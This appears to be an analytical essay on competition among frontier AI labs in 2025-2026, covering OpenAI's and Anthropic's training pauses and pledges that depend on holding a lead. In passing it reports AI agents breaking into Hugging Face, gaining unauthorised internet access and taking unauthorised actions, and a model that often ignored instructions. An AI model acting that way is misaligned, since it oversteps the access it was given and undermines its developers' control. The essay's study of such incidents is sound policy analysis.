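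Cheap imitation probably helps laggards as well, since a developer can study any model that a rival publishes. But free models also make it easier to leave the race, as 01.AI and Character.AI found. Character.AI replaced its own models partly with Meta's Llama, so it could quit at a lower cost because Meta had stayed in the race and given its models away.

Some laggards may have stayed in the race because their odds were good enough. xAI had come so close to first place in 2025 that it could reasonably expect another chance. In March 2025, Lee predicted that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would be the only major model developers left in China. *Only DeepSeek, Alibaba, and ByteDance Will Survive AI Competition in China* (Zhang, 2025) reports his forecast alongside the decline of the start-ups. TechNode (2025) lists both Moonshot and 01.AI among the six leading start-ups. By August 2026, Moonshot's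 best model scored higher than Alibaba's or DeepSeek's, although its lead over Alibaba's was within the margin of error. Lee may have been right about his own company's chances but wrong about Moonshot's.

A company may also want to stay near the front to influence how others behave. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that good practices at his company spread to its competitors, which he calls a race to the top. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy also encourages everyone to race towards superintelligence, and that a company could set an example from second place. If Mowshowitz is right about second place, Amodei's argument gives Anthropic a reason to remain a serious competitor but not to insist on leading.

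### Pauses for safety and security

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work in 2026, but they meant to resume it, and neither said it was falling behind. OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says it immediately stopped some uses of frontier models in its research clusters, and tighter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding successful attempts, were still on hold while smaller ones continued. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources to safety. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

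In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared that August to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. He acknowledged that AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Without one, a competitor was free to use OpenAI's pause to catch up.

At the end of August, Anthropic also disclosed a pause. Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had stopped some training after its Claude models took unauthorised actions, and that it had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described the pause as a temporary halt to reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's own post put its length at several weeks.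 Rivals therefore learned of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses only after they had begun.

A developer can resume training weeks before saying so publicly, as OpenAI did after its second pause. On 20 September, one of its agents gained unauthorised access to the internet. Five days later, OpenAI announced that it had partly suspended training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but didn't announce this until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported both dates that day.

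When a pause is temporary, the detection lag matters for the restart as well as the stop. A competitor that stopped in response to OpenAI's announcement and waited for news of a restart would have stayed idle for 22 days after OpenAI resumed work. A company deciding whether to match a rival's pause would need to know when the rival stopped and when it restarted.

OpenAI also kept selling its existing products and releasing new ones. On 28 September, it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade to its flagship model, because the model often ignored instructions. The next day, it launched a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol. An outsider who judged only by product releases could have missed the pause.

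No incident prompted Anthropic's next delay. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei said that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves, which a thief could copy). Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

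This resembles the behaviour of the leader in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which waits for safety to catch up before it advances. But it is only one case, and the evidence comes from the company itself. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October, but nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can see when training begins. The claim carries some weight because a false statement in a prospectus is a legal risk. Rivals still have to rely on Anthropic for the length of the delay and the standard for ending it.

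Rivals couldn't confirm the delay from test scores either. At the usual rate of progress on Epoch's index, a six-week delay lowers a developer's score by about 1.6 points, well within the margin of error. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In August, Anthropic's visible lead over OpenAI was only about three weeks, so a delay can be long enough to lose first place but too short for rivals to detect.

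Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. He recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests that he would accept a longer wait for Anthropic if every developer had to do the same. He doesn't want a complete stop, and he gave Anthropic's position relative to China as part of the context. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

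### Promises that depend on a lead

Both companies have also made promises about what they would do if one developer got ahead. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI gave security as the reason for its pauses in 2026, so they don't show whether it would keep this promise.

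The suggested trigger depends on how close the leading project is to AGI, and hardly at all on how far behind OpenAI is. Suppose AGI is 20 points above the leader's current score and the leader improves by 14 points a year. The leader should then reach AGI in about 17 months. Read literally, the promise could require OpenAI to stop even if it were only a month behind, much as a firm stops under epsilon-preemption. If AGI were 60 points away, the leader would need more than four years, and OpenAI could continue even if it were two years behind.

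A project that hides its progress could pass the two-year mark without OpenAI knowing. The leader has a good reason to reveal its progress, since OpenAI would then stop competing and start helping. But the leader would have to prove how close it was without leaking its methods, and OpenAI would still have to accept that the project was safe and shared OpenAI's values. OpenAI could reject a true claim on any of these grounds, particularly since there is no agreed definition of AGI.

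Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. To know whether it has such a lead, Anthropic has to compare its unreleased models with models that its rivals may not have disclosed.

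Suppose a company counts three months as a significant lead, is one month ahead in public and releases its models four months after finishing them. If its rival releases models after one month, the company's real lead is four months, which is significant, but if the rival also waits four months, the real lead is only one. The company has to guess how long the rival waits. If it assumes that rivals are hiding a lot of progress, it will almost never pause, and a company that prefers to continue can make the same assumption.

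The condition also requires restraint when a leader has a lot to lose. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, with a hazard of 0.15, a profit-seeking leader waits for its rival only if its lead is seven months or less. If Anthropic counted only leads longer than that as significant, its policy would require a pause in exactly the cases where such a leader would prefer to race. A short pause that ended before the rival caught up would be easier to justify.

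Anthropic may already have given up part of a lead. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei said that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He said this months afterwards, and outsiders can't easily check how large the lead was. In November, Anthropic delayed training even though he described the leading American companies as close together. This went further than the lead condition seems to require, so the condition is an unreliable guide to when the company will slow down.

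In June, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic also pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. This condition avoids the problem of measuring a lead, but it requires proof that several companies have stopped, including any that prefer to work in secret. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. That gives rivals better information about Anthropic, but both of Anthropic's conditions depend on what it can learn about its rivals.
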